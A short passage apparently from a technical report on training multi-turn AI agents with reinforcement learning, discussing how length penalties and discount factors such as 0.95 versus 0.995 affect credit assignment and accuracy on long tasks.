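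The last column of the table is the most direct evidence on whether discounting only breaks ties. Here the length penalty applied only to tasks where all the agent's sampled attempts had succeeded, yet the two larger models still lost more than four points. The agent apparently learned to be brief on tasks it could already do, then was also brief on tasks where it needed more turns. The theorem of Ayoub and colleagues concerns the best policy in a given set, so it doesn't rule out such side effects during training.

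The two sets of results are compatible, because Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1 and didn't adjust $\gamma$ to preserve accuracy. Setting $\gamma = 0.95$ gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, which is short for tasks that take 31. *IterResearch* (2025) trains a research agent with $\gamma = 0.995$ per step. At that value, the first turn of a successful 31-turn attempt would keep 86% of the credit for the final reward, compared with 21% at 0.95.
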